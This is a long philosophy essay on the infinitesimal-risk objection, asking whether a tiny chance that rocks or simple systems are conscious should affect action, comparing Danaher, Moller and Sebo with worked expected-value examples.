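# Tiny probabilities of consciousness: should the remote chance that rocks or simple systems can suffer affect what we do?

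## The objection and the reasoning it attacks

The infinitesimal-risk objection is an argument in ethics against letting very small chances of wrongdoing guide what people do. In *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, Danaher (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Galway, illustrates it with rocks. There may be a tiny chance that rocks are conscious, in which case people might cause them terrible pain by standing on them. Anyone who thinks a chance of suffering is a reason for care should, it seems, take this chance into account too. Danaher reports two complaints about this conclusion: it seems to reduce the reasoning to absurdity, and taking such extreme uncertainty seriously would "undermine moral agency".

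People commonly use the reasoning under attack when they argue about eating animals, abortion, patients who cannot communicate and, in Danaher's main case, robots and AI programs. If it fails when applied to rocks, the arguments about animals and patients need to be revised before anyone can rely on them.

### Where the worry comes from

Danaher attributes the worry to "some" rather than claiming it as his own. His note cites only one work, Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial suffering* (2021), for arguments of this kind about artificial minds. Metzinger calls for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The citation seems puzzling, because Metzinger is asking people to heed an uncertain risk, while the worry is that heeding such risks is absurd.

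Moller's *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011) gives a clearer early statement of the objection, though it does not mention rocks. Moller considers the view that a person must refrain from any act that carries even the slightest moral risk. He replies that this would leave no permissible option whenever there are moral considerations against both acting and not acting. Danaher's blog post on the paper, *How should we respond to moral risk? (Part Two)* (2013), which also does not mention rocks, calls this view "Paralysis" and dismisses it because every decision carries some moral risk.

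Danaher also credits Moller with the reply that we should ignore infinitesimal risks, as we do elsewhere, but Moller doesn't give this advice in his paper. The nearest passage is the one just described, where he adds that nobody has to ruin their life to avoid a remote chance of a trivial wrong. A few pages earlier he recommends taking "all or nearly all moral risks" seriously, and his considered view is that moral risk is a reason to be weighed against what we would give up by avoiding it. Danaher reports the other reply more accurately. Matheson's *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (2021) defends a principle that forbids only significant moral risks.

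### Terms, and a small sum

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, and moral patienthood is the state of being one. Most people think a dog is a moral patient and a car is not. Scratching the car may be wrong, but the person wronged is its owner.

A being is conscious if it has subjective experience of any kind. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Every sentient being is therefore conscious, but something could in principle be conscious without being sentient, for example if it experienced colour but no pleasure or distress. Metzinger holds that all and only sentient beings have moral standing, a "Principle of Pathocentrism" quoted in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023). The rock example requires only a weaker claim, which Danaher writes that most people accept, that certain mental properties are enough for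 moral status, even if a being could have it in some other way.

Stepping on a rock hurts it only if the rock is conscious, it can have bad experiences, and being stepped on causes them. Each added condition can only lower the probability, so the chance of hurting the rock is at most the chance that it is conscious, and probably much lower.

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

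EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

*Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes maximising this quantity as the standard account of deciding under uncertainty, and extends it to doubts about morality. A person considers every hypothesis they believe to some degree, and weighs how likely each one is against how much would be at stake if it were true.

Suppose a gardener wants to dig a new bed. The bed is worth 2 units to her, and leaving the ground alone is worth 0. If the worms in the soil are sentient, digging will cause them pain worth −10. If her credence that they are sentient is 0.1, the expected value of digging is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × (2 − 10)) = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so she digs. At a credence of 0.3, it is 1.4 − 2.4 = −1, so she doesn't dig. The break-even credence is 0.2. At one in a million, the expected value is 1.99999, so the worms' possible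 pain is still counted but makes no practical difference.

Moral risk is the chance that an act one thinks permissible is wrong. The gardener who digs despite a 0.1 probability that worms feel pain runs this risk. She may be wrong about the facts, if worms do feel pain, or about moral principle, if she knows everything about worms but misjudges how much their pain matters. Danaher thinks the line between these two mistakes is blurry, and he counts doubt about whether a being has the properties required for moral status as a kind of moral uncertainty.

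### The risk asymmetry argument

A person who is unsure of a being's moral status can go wrong in two ways. Danaher illustrates them with a patient who has locked-in syndrome, a condition that leaves people almost wholly paralysed and so makes their minds hard to reach. Call the patient X. Danaher sets out the possibilities in a table:

| | People treat X as a moral patient | People treat X as a mere thing |
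|---|---|---|
| **X is a moral patient** | True positive: they rightly include X | False negative: they wrongly exclude X |
| **X is not a moral patient** | False positive: they wrongly include X | True negative: they rightly exclude X |

The risk asymmetry argument starts from the thought that the two errors may differ greatly in how bad they are. A false negative could mean cruelty, kept up for years, towards someone who deserved consideration. A false positive may cost no more than some wasted kindness. Danaher reconstructs the argument in six steps, which come to this:

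1. You must choose between option A and option B, and you are unsure which of them is morally acceptable.
2. To settle the matter you would have to know a moral fact X, which you do not know for sure and perhaps cannot. (X now stands for a fact, no longer for the patient.)
3. If X is true, A is clearly unacceptable and B is acceptable.
4. If X is false, both are acceptable, and A has at most a slight advantage.
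5. You ought to minimise expected moral costs, at least where those costs are obvious.
6. So you ought to choose B, even though you remain unsure about X.

The standard example is a choice between a meat dish and a vegetarian one. If eating animals is gravely wrong, the meat dish is unacceptable. If it isn't, both dishes are fine and the meat is merely tastier. As Moller remarks, no moral view seems to forbid avoiding meat, so only the meat dish carries moral risk.

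Suppose a walker can cross a yard over gravel or over a boardwalk that takes ten seconds longer. Let X be the claim that walking on gravel causes the gravel great pain. If X is true, the gravel route is unacceptable and the boardwalk is acceptable, assuming that wood raises no similar worry. If X is false, both are acceptable and the gravel route is slightly better. The first four steps hold as well here as they did for the meat, because none of them mentions how likely X is. Probability enters only at step 5, through the word "expected", and step 5 sets no minimum probability. Read literally, step 5 also considers only how morally bad each option is, and losing ten seconds is hardly morally bad. On that reading, it favors the boardwalk at any credence above zero, whether one in ten or one in a trillion.

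Danaher considers several responses to the objection. One is to ignore tiny risks. He finds this "not entirely satisfactory" because someone then has to decide which risks are significant, and because people who think the chance of a conscious robot is close to zero would dismiss the argument about robots. Another response is to let the argument's force depend on each person's credences, a position he finds in Nicholas Agar's work on machines that might have minds. Two people with different credences could then have different duties towards the same stones.

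His other suggestion is to weigh the risk against the benefits. He argues that those who call it absurd to take rocks seriously assume that the risk of mistreating rocks would then outweigh the benefits of carrying on as we are. That assumption may be false, since the chance may be small enough, and the benefits large enough, that we need not change how we live. For the walker, this means including the ten seconds in the calculation. If the gravel's pain would count as 1,000 units of harm and the chance of it is one in a trillion, the expected harm is a billionth of a unit, which almost any convenience outweighs. This suggestion loosens step 5 so that a benefit can count against a risk even if giving it up would not strictly be a moral cost.

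### The objection in numbered premises

Danaher gives the objection in a few sentences. Written out as a reductio, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it, the version that ends in paralysis runs as follows:

1. No reasonable person's credence that rocks are conscious is exactly zero.
2. We must heed every non-zero chance that an act is seriously wrong.
3. Almost every act affects rocks or simple systems.
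4. So no act is free of moral risk.
5. So we cannot act.

The case for premise 1 is that a credence of zero is a claim to certainty, and the theory of consciousness is a poor place to be certain. Premise 3 looks safe. Even a person who stays where they are is standing on something, and standing on rocks is all that Danaher's example requires. (Strictly, "almost every act" supports only "almost no act is free of risk", but a critic will not lose sleep over the exceptions.)

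The word "heed" is ambiguous in this argument. It can mean giving a chance some weight or refraining from the act. If it means giving weight, premise 2 is attractive but the conclusion does not follow, because a person can give weight to the risks of every option and then take the smallest. If it means refraining, the conclusion follows, but premise 2 is then the extreme view that Moller describes only to reject.

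The risk asymmetry argument does not support the stronger reading. Its third and fourth steps together require an option B that is acceptable whether X is true or false. If every option carries a risk of serious wrong, no such B exists and the argument does not apply. A defender can therefore accept that every act carries some moral risk without these six steps leading to paralysis, but still has to explain the boardwalk case.

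### Three charges under one name

Critics who use the example of rocks may be making any of at least three objections, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The mildest objection is that the reasoning leads to absurd verdicts, such as that a walker should take the boardwalk or a builder should leave the quarry alone. For this objection to succeed, a critic has to show that the verdict still follows once the downsides of acting on it are counted, and it plainly doesn't for a single stone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being conscious. The objection is harder to answer when the stakes are enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the wider problem of improbable considerations with very high stakes dominating decisions. According to the entry, this problem affects both consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes,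 and non-consequentialists, so giving up expected value doesn't guarantee avoiding it.

The charge of paralysis is separate from the charge of absurd verdicts, and the two can't both be true of the same choice. If the reasoning implies that the walker should take the boardwalk, then it permits at least one route, whereas paralysis means that every route is forbidden. Paralysis would require a rule that prohibits acts outright when they carry a risk. Expected value reasoning ranks the options instead, and with finitely many options and finite sums, there is always an option that no other option beats.

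Another objection is that the calculations would take too much work, even if they gave sensible results. A walk to the corner shop disturbs thousands of stones, as well as door sensors and moss, and a person who tried to estimate the chance and size of each possible harm before leaving would never finish. This is an objection to using the reasoning as a method for making decisions, and it can be sound even if the reasoning is right about which act is best. Drivers, for example, rely on habits that came from earlier thinking about collisions instead of working out the probability of every collision before they set off.

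Danaher's phrase about undermining moral agency could express either the second charge or the third, and he does not say which he means. In his accepted preprint, he claimed without qualification that taking moral uncertainty seriously would undermine agency. In the published article, he restricts the claim to "this extreme form" of uncertainty. The restriction matters because the broader claim would also count against caution about animals.

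### Where the answers break the argument

People who would weigh every chance in proportion to its size can accept the first four lines of the reductio but deny that the fifth follows, because some options are still better than others even when every option carries some risk. Moller also disputes the last step. He thinks a moral risk is a reason against an act, but that the burdens of avoiding the risk can override that reason.

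Others reject premise 2, the claim that we must heed every non-zero chance, but their reasons differ. Matheson holds that we must be cautious only where the risk of serious wrong is significant. Defenders of a probability threshold would give no weight to any possibility below a set number. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this policy discounting and argues against it. Those who demand evidence first care less about how small the probability is than about what it is based on, and they think we need not consider a possibility that nothing supports.

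A critic of the reductio can also deny premise 1 and hold that the right credence for a rock is zero, or that no number is right. Few people would dispute premise 3 if "affects" means only that people touch, move and break rocks. The premise becomes doubtful if "affects" means doing something that would be bad for a rock with feelings, since nobody knows what that would be.

### Three test cases

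These answers are easiest to compare using fixed numbers. Suppose the chance of being sentient is one in a trillion for a rock, one in two thousand for a simple system, such as a small device that registers damage and backs away from its source, and one in twenty for an animal whose capacity for pain is disputed. These figures are assumptions, not based on any measurement or theory of consciousness, and one in twenty may well be far too low for most animals.

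The figures are useful for their relative sizes. By these estimates, the animal is a hundred times more likely to be sentient than the simple system, which is five hundred million times more likely to be sentient than the rock. Many people want the animal's possible sentience to affect what people do, but hardly anyone wants the rock's to. The simple system is a harder case, since a threshold of one in a thousand excludes it but one in ten thousand includes it. Each figure gives only the chance of sentience. How bad a harm would be, and whether a given treatment would cause it, require separate estimates.

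## Counting every chance in proportion to its size

One answer to the boardwalk case is to apply expected value reasoning without modifying it. On this no-threshold view, every possibility gets weight in a decision in proportion to its probability, however small. A one-in-a-trillion chance of pain counts for a trillionth as much as the same pain would if it were certain.

The case for the view starts with small risks that people already take seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo says that a drunk driver's chance of killing someone may be only one in a hundred or one in a thousand, yet that can be reason enough to call a taxi. He also cites the film *Oppenheimer*, in which the physicist learns of some chance that testing a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere and kill everybody. Sebo thinks that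 if the chance was one in a thousand, or even one in a hundred thousand, going ahead might still have been right, but ignoring the risk would have been wrong.

Both examples involve chances far larger than one in a trillion, so a defender of the no-threshold view needs another argument. The usual one is that there is no obvious place to set a threshold. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a pedestrian matters, then a one-in-two-thousand chance presumably matters about half as much, and it is hard to see how small the chance would have to be before a possible death counted for nothing. The proportional rule doesn't need a threshold. It also explains, without another principle, why an animal's possible pain should matter a good deal and a rock's hardly at all.

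### Sebo's three principles

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for treating beings that may be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply our credence that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Suppose our credence that an animal is sentient is 0.05, and its pain, if it has any, would matter as much as a dog's. Under the expected value principle, we give its possible pain a twentieth of the weight of the dog's. The fraction measures our uncertainty rather than how sentient the animal is, since it may be in agony or feel nothing.

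Other writers reason as Sebo does. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* lists Chan, Horta and Tomasik among those who apply an expected value framework to beings such as crustaceans and insects.

Sebo finds the incautionary principle the least plausible of the three. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, he imagines being 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants are not sentient and 10% confident in one on which they are. It seems wrong to him simply to proceed as though plants feel nothing, because that ignores the 10% entirely. He compares this with killing someone when you are 90% confident in a moral theory that permits it and 10% confident in one that forbids it. He also argues that every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes, more often by excluding beings than by including too many, and he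 sees little reason to think ours is the first to have included everyone it should.

These are good reasons to reject the incautionary principle as a general policy, but they don't show that every chance counts. The killing example is persuasive largely because 10% is a large chance. If the chance were one in a trillion, going ahead would mostly stop seeming wrong. The historical argument is also weaker for things like rocks, because the beings that people wrongly excluded had a good deal in common with those they already included.

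The slogan of Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) is that if you might matter, we should assume you do, but its main claim is more limited. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo 2024) explains that the book calls for at least some moral consideration for any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, a figure Sebo had already used with Robert Long in a paper on AI systems. He presents this as something people can accept while they disagree about the rest. The book leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance merits consideration, and whether beings that are more likely to matter merit more of it. So it is compatible with the no-threshold view but doesn't assert it, although Sebo calls the book "moderate relative to my own views". Of the three test cases, the book's standard requires us to consider the animal, but leaves open whether to consider the rock or the simple system,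 whose one-in-two-thousand chance falls just short.

### What the sums come to

We count a painful injury as 1 unit of harm and a short detour as a millionth of a unit. We assume that walking straight on will certainly injure whatever is in the path if it is sentient, that the injury would be equally bad for all three, and that the detour hurts nothing. The expected harm of walking on then equals the probability that the thing in the path is sentient.

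| In the path | Expected harm of walking on | Cost of the detour | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.000000000001 (10⁻¹²) | 0.000001 (10⁻⁶) | Walk on |
| Simple system | 0.0005 | 0.000001 | Detour |
| Animal | 0.05 | 0.000001 | Detour |

The inconvenience of the detour is a million times greater than the expected harm to the rock, so the walker can go straight on without denying that the rock might be sentient. The expected harm is five hundred times greater than the inconvenience for the simple system and fifty thousand times greater for the animal.

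In this example, the walker should go around a small device that backs away from damage because the detour is an extremely small inconvenience. Some people will think this silly, but the verdict would change if the detour were much more burdensome. Since the injury counts as 1, the greatest inconvenience the walker should accept to avoid a being equals the probability that it is sentient.

| Cost of avoiding the being | Rock | Simple system | Animal |
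|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Walk on | Avoid | Avoid |
| 0.001 | Walk on | Walk on | Avoid |
| 0.1 | Walk on | Walk on | Walk on |

The bottom row may trouble people who care about animals. There, the calculation allows the walker to run a one-in-twenty risk of causing a painful injury to spare herself something a tenth as bad. A defender of the calculation has to accept this or argue that causing an injury is worse than suffering an equal one, so the injury should count for more than 1.

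If the detour takes ten seconds, treating it as one millionth as bad as a painful injury makes the injury as bad as ten million seconds of detours, or about 116 days, which seems high. If the detour were a hundred times worse, the injury would be as bad as about 28 hours of detours, and all three verdicts in the first table would stay the same. The verdict on the simple system changes only if the detour is more than five hundred times as bad as first assumed. The verdict on the rock changes if the injury would be more than a million times worse, if the walker's credence rises above one in a million, or if enough rocks are at stake at once.

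### Precaution without a threshold

The precautionary principle gives very different results if it applies to every non-zero chance, because it leaves probability out of the calculation. If a rock might be sentient, the walker must treat it as sentient, so its possible injury counts as 1 instead of 10⁻¹². Every "walk on" in the second table changes to "avoid". She would have to accept a loss a tenth as bad as a painful injury to spare a stone that almost certainly feels nothing. Critics are right that this version of the principle leads to absurd verdicts.

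In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books including Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) quote Sebo as writing that if a harm might occur, "we should assume that it will occur for practical purposes". They note that he stays neutral between this view and one that multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, and they doubt that he means it literally. They object that one chance in a trillion is too small to justify assuming the harm will occur. They add that possible harms can exclude each other. A victim might die now, or might survive and feel pain later, and nobody can consistently assume both. Multiplying avoids this problem, because a person can give each outcome some probability without believing that either will happen.

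Treating every possible being as sentient also makes it hard to choose between them. On a narrow path, the walker might have to tread on either the rock or the animal. If she assumes that both would suffer the same injury, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she weights the injury by each one's probability of being sentient, the expected harm to the animal is fifty billion times greater. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sebo imagines a burning house with an ordinary lobster at one end and a lobster made of silicon chips at the other. Both might be sentient, but he would save the ordinary one because it is at least a little more likely to be.

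A defender of precaution can avoid the absurd conclusions by requiring precautions only above some minimum probability of consciousness. The rock is then excluded, but only because of this added threshold.

### The costs of including too much

The tables above weigh the costs of a single step against its benefits, as Danaher suggests doing before anyone calls the reasoning absurd. His own method is broader, covering the costs and benefits of wrongly including a being and the costs and benefits of wrongly excluding it. He objects that the usual risk asymmetry argument considers only the costs of each error. He applies his method to robots and AI programs, but the main cost he identifies could arise with any being whose status is in doubt.

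Granting moral status to a being with no interests takes up time, attention and money that could have gone to a being that has them. The loss grows with the status granted. In Danaher's example, people who wrongly give a mouse a small degree of moral status may only take a little more care around rodents. If they wrongly give it a status close to a human's, they will have to abandon pest control and devote great effort to protecting mice. Similarly, making an occasional detour to avoid stones would waste little, but closing every quarry would waste an enormous amount.

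Someone might object that practising concern strengthens it, so people who are careful with beings that may not be conscious become kinder to everyone. Parents often say that a second child doesn't halve their love for the first. Danaher, who has two children, finds the comparison appealing but doesn't quite believe it, because two children still have to share a parent's time.

Danaher finds some support in a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues. They recruited about a thousand US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to place family, friends, ethnically different people, parrots, rainforests and so on within a circle of moral concern. A third of them put animals and nature ahead of marginalised or stigmatised people. Participants who leaned towards nature handed out the same total concern as those who leaned towards humans,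 which suggests that moral concern is finite. Danaher warns against reading too much into one study with an unrepresentative sample. As he describes it, the study also compares different people's rankings at one time, so it can't show that coming to care about rainforests made anyone care less about people. Placing an animal within a circle of concern is also very different from giving money to help it.

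Sebo agrees that both errors can do harm but weighs them differently. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that treating a subject as an object is always bad for the subject, whereas treating an object as a subject does harm only when it takes something away from real subjects, which it often doesn't. He also thinks wrongful exclusion is currently the more likely mistake, because whole economies depend on using nonhumans, which gives people a motive to deny that nonhumans matter. Danaher tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion about artificial beings, partly because people could avoid wronging them by not making them, though that option doesn't exist for rocks.

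For a single rock, this dispute hardly matters, since even a tiny cost of wasted care exceeds the expected benefit.

It is unclear which benefits can be weighed against the risk. Danaher weighs the "moral benefits" of carrying on as normal against the risk that rocks can suffer. But when he discusses artificial beings, he says that keeping resources for ourselves seems self-interested and doesn't look like a moral benefit. These remarks are consistent if the benefits of using rocks go largely to others, as when a quarry supplies stone for a hospital. The walker's ten seconds, however, are her own, so they count for nothing if only moral benefits can offset a moral risk. The arithmetic therefore depends on giving her convenience some weight, though only more than a trillionth of the weight given to a painful injury.

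### Keeping rocks out of mind

The walker need not calculate endlessly, because the time she spends thinking counts too. Suppose she takes ten seconds to consider whether to step on a particular stone, and losing those ten seconds is as bad as making the detour, a millionth of a unit. Thinking can prevent at most the expected harm to the stone, a trillionth of a unit, so she does better not to think about it. She can settle the question once for ordinary stones, make a habit of ignoring them, and reconsider only if she learns something new.

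A habit covers many acts, so we should add up the expected harm from all of them. If she treads on ten thousand stones in a day, the total expected harm is 10⁻⁸, which is still only a hundredth as bad as one detour.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sebo says something similar about much larger chances. He says even a one-in-a-thousand risk might, for many purposes, be low enough to "put it out of mind in practice", although in some cases the stakes are grave enough that we should still consider it. He also distinguishes having a claim to help from receiving it. If twenty people are drowning and a lifeboat has room for five, the rescuer should take five, but the other fifteen still matter, and it would be monstrous to throw rocks at them because they weren't chosen.

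Two people can both walk over gravel without worrying about it, but for different reasons. Suppose Ana thinks the chance that stones can suffer counts but is too small to be worth the trouble, while Ben thinks a one-in-a-trillion chance has no weight at all. If two routes were equally good except that one crossed gravel, Ana would have a tiny reason to take the other route, and Ben would have none. If new evidence raised the chance to one in a billion, Ana's reason for care would become a thousand times stronger, though still far too weak to justify a detour. Ben would have no reason for care until the chance passed his threshold.

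Ana concedes to the critic that, in daily life, the remote chance that rocks can suffer should not affect what we do. But this doesn't rescue the critic's reductio, which was meant to show that the reasoning that tells us to be careful with animals also leads to absurd behaviour towards rocks. Ana follows the same rule in both cases, and she walks around the animal and over the rock. This is how people ordinarily behave, which counts in favour of the rule.

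The critic's better objection is that whether we may walk on gravel should not depend on a number. If the detour is one millionth as bad for Ana as being stepped on would be for a sentient stone, she may ignore the stone only if her credence that it is sentient is below one in a million. A neighbour whose credence is one in a hundred thousand ought to take the boardwalk every time. Few people could tell by introspection which of these credences they have.

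Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find a similar gap in *The Moral Circle*. Sebo writes that he can permissibly neglect the risks to microbes in many cases and should not devote his life to the ones in his body, but the reviewers find his basis for this unclear. He also writes that our moral faculties are outdated, which makes it awkward for him to rely on the feeling that a life spent nursing bacteria would be ridiculous. An expected value calculation could supply a basis, but someone would have to do it, and with that many microbes the result might not support his conclusion.

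Sebo accepted some of this discomfort in 2018. He concluded that morality is more demanding than we might have thought, and that it involves more "cluelessness", meaning that we often can't tell which of our acts would be better. A critic who is sure that she may walk on gravel, however likely she thinks it is that rocks can suffer, will want a reason to exclude rocks before anyone multiplies that probability by the amount of suffering at stake.

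## Moller: moral risk as a reason to be weighed against costs

Moller's article explains why a chance of wrongdoing is a reason against an act and what can override that reason. It gives no reason to exclude rocks from the calculation at the outset, contrary to Danaher's report.

Moller begins with someone who has examined every argument she knows against some act and concluded that they all fail. He thinks she should still consider the chance that she was wrong to reject one of them. His main example is an argument against abortion. According to this argument, killing is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and abortion deprives a fetus of such a future. One can reply that the fetus is not the same individual as the later child, since no memories or intentions connect them. But this reply relies on a disputed theory of personal identity. On a rival theory,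 people are living organisms, so the fetus and the child are the same individual. Moller doubts that anyone should be very confident about which theory is right.

Moller traces the chance of error to the difficulty of the subject, not to the mere fact that people disagree. He gives the analogy of a husband who risks everything he has on a company's shares after some complicated calculations and insists that any chance of a mistake is negligible. Knowing all the facts doesn't remove the chance of error. John Newton, a slave ship captain who became an abolitionist, knew how slaves were treated while he was still trading in them, but only later saw that this was a reason to stop.

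### The two extremes

Moller defends a view between two extremes. One is that moral risk never matters, and the other is that nobody may ever take a moral risk, however slight. He finds something close to the first in the work of Simon May on political disagreement. May holds that a citizen's doubt about her own position is "normatively inert" until someone gives her reasons to think she is actually wrong.

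Moller's first case against this extreme concerns Frank, the dean of a large medical school, who has to choose between two research plans. They seem equally good, except that plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible. Most think plan A is too, but four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to study the question himself and no special reason to distrust the four. He chooses plan A to save paperwork. Moller expects readers to think that Frank has given too little weight to the possibility of wrongdoing, even though plan A is more likely than not to be permissible.

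Frank relies on other people's judgement, so Moller adds a case in which the person does the moral reasoning herself. Sally has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be severely disabled, though with a life worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a healthy child. She reasons that conceiving now would harm nobody, because a child conceived later would be a different child and this one would never exist. She thinks this reasoning is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but sees that if it is mistaken, conceiving now is probably a serious wrong. She does it anyway because it is a little more convenient. Many readers will condemn Sally because they reject her reasoning, and Moller asks them to set that aside. He thinks she is open to criticism even from her own point of view, because she had doubts and waiting would have been only slightly inconvenient.

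Moller supports both verdicts with an argument from regret. People sometimes discover that they valued the wrong things. For example, a man might have an affair because he thinks only pleasure matters, then later come to care about loyalty. Since anyone can foresee such regret, Moller thinks we already have a reason to take seriously the chance that we are making a mistake.

The chance of wrongdoing is large in both of Moller's cases. Four of Frank's ten advisers object to plan A, Sally's odds are close to even, and each would give up almost nothing by taking the safe option. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a thousand would criticise Frank and Sally as readily as Moller does. So the cases count against the claim that moral risk never matters, but they don't support his stronger claim that we should take "all or nearly all moral risks" seriously. To support that, he would need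 a case in which a very small chance of wrongdoing changes what someone should do, and he doesn't give one.

Moller has two arguments against the other extreme, the view that people may never take moral risks. In the first, he asks readers to imagine a charlatan who gives flimsy philosophical arguments for making an enormous sacrifice to avoid a trivial wrong. If people may never take moral risks, they have to make the sacrifice even though the chance of wrongdoing is tiny.

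His second argument is that such a rule can leave no permissible option. The clearest example is euthanasia, which he discusses elsewhere in the article. A doctor might do wrong by ending the life of an infant who will soon die anyway, but she might also do wrong by letting the infant suffer horribly until then. If she is forbidden to take any moral risk, both options are forbidden, though she has to choose one. Perhaps a few choices really are tragic in this way, but nearly all of them would be if one-in-a-trillion chances of doing wrong counted.

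### The five factors

Moller lists five things to consider when deciding whether to take a moral risk: how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much refraining would burden the agent, how responsible the agent is for facing the choice, and whether refraining also carries a moral risk. He says the list isn't complete. The table shows how the five apply to the three test cases, assuming that a ten-second detour would avoid stepping on the thing and that the only possible wrong is causing it pain.

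| Factor | Rock | Simple system | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of wrongdoing | At most one in a trillion | At most one in two thousand | At most one in twenty |
| Gravity of the wrong | Severe pain | Severe pain | Severe pain |
| Cost of refraining | Ten seconds | Ten seconds | Ten seconds |
| Responsibility for the choice | Slight for a passer-by, greater for whoever laid the gravel | Slight for a passer-by, greater for the maker | Slight for a passer-by, greater for the breeder |
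| Moral risk of refraining | Probably larger than the risk of going ahead | Usually smaller | Usually much smaller |

Moller gives no formula for combining these factors. In a footnote he warns against treating likelihood and gravity as precise quantities, and says it is unclear whether the relevant functions are linear. On his view, halving the chance of wrongdoing need not halve the reason against the act. Under the expected value calculation, the walker may run a one-in-twenty risk of causing a painful injury to spare herself something a tenth as bad. Moller could agree, but he could also give a one-in-twenty chance of hurting another creature more weight than the calculation does.

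Moller lets the agent's own burdens count, so the walker may weigh her ten seconds against the stone's possible pain. Danaher wondered about this factor when he first wrote about the article, because he wasn't sure whether Moller's argument concerned rational or moral decisions. Moller's criticism of Ted Lockhart suggests an answer. Lockhart's stricter principle is that it is irrational to do something that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. Moller objects that a woman considering an abortion could accept that she has some moral reason against it and still reply that her other reasons are much stronger. He claims only that the moral reason exists and that personal burdens can override it. But taking on those burdens isn't itself a moral risk. For example, a parent who ruins his life to give his child a small benefit "might be crazy but he's not immoral".

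People must give up more to avoid wrongdoing when they are responsible for facing the choice than when a third party forced it on them. A company that builds devices that retreat from damage therefore has a weaker excuse for smashing a few in testing than a pedestrian has for smashing one found on the pavement. For rocks, responsibility makes little practical difference, because the reason to spare a rock would still be tiny even if it were greatly strengthened.

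The fifth factor matters much more for rocks. Moller says we should weigh the net moral risk, which is the risk of acting minus the risk of refraining. Suppose the detour crosses a lawn, where the walker has one chance in a billion of crushing an insect that has one chance in twenty of being sentient. Her chance of hurting a sentient insect is one in twenty billion, which is fifty times her chance of hurting a sentient rock. If the injuries would be equally bad, stepping on the rock is the more cautious choice. The risk asymmetry argument needs a safe option, and with chances this small there is hardly ever one, because few detours are even as safe as this. Moller thinks clear asymmetries of risk are rare in controversial moral questions generally, so he regards arguments from moral risk as limited in application.

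He is also wary of extending the argument to law. A person who refrains from an act usually bears the burden herself, but a legislator who bans it imposes that burden on others, which would be a serious wrong if the act was permissible. Banning quarrying for the sake of the stones would carry its own moral risk, because it would take away people's livelihoods and very probably prevent no suffering.

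### The threshold that Moller did not set

Danaher claims that Moller would ignore infinitesimal risks. The only work by Moller that Danaher cites for this is the 2011 article, without a page number. In that article, Moller gives no probability below which a moral risk stops counting.

The example of the charlatan doesn't fill the gap either, because Danaher's rock shares only its minuscule chance of wrongdoing. Walking around a rock takes little effort, and the pain would be tremendous if the rock felt any. Moller varies the likelihood of wrongdoing, its gravity and the burden of avoiding the act all at once, so his example can't show that a minuscule chance is enough by itself to excuse the agent.

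Danaher may have based his reading on two of Moller's phrases. Moller repeatedly calls the chance of being wrong about abortion "non-negligible", which suggests that some chances are negligible. And "nearly all" allows for a few moral risks that nobody has to take seriously. Perhaps he would include the risk of hurting rocks. But he doesn't say which risks he has in mind, or that improbability is the reason nobody has to take them seriously. He might equally mean wrongs that are likely but very trivial.

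Danaher's earlier summary of the article, in two posts on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, follows it more closely. The first post, *How should we respond to moral risk?* (2013), covers how someone might be wrong about abortion. The second sets out the two extremes, the middle view and the five factors. He doesn't attribute the advice to ignore tiny risks to Moller in either post. He remarks that a 0.4 probability of error would seem to count for more than a probability of 0.0001, but he doesn't suggest that the smaller one counts for nothing.

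Stairs (2015), a colleague of Moller's, does give advice like this. A reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, worried that even a slight chance that bacteria deserve human-like moral status would demand serious concessions, because there are so many of them. Stairs recommended Moller's article and added his own view that with bacteria the moral risks are "low enough to be discounted". He said he couldn't even imagine what it would mean for bacteria to have the moral status of earthworms. This suggests that he doubts whether the hypothesis makes sense at all, which is a different objection from saying that the chance is small.

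### Weatherson's objection

Some philosophers defend the first extreme, which Moller rejects. Weatherson (2014) does so in *Running Risks Morally*, at least for doubts about morality itself. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu, prefers steak, and is almost certain, correctly, that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks Carla does wrong if she uses the bottle, even if nobody is poisoned. He thinks Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak, and that the small chance she is mistaken shouldn't affect her choice.

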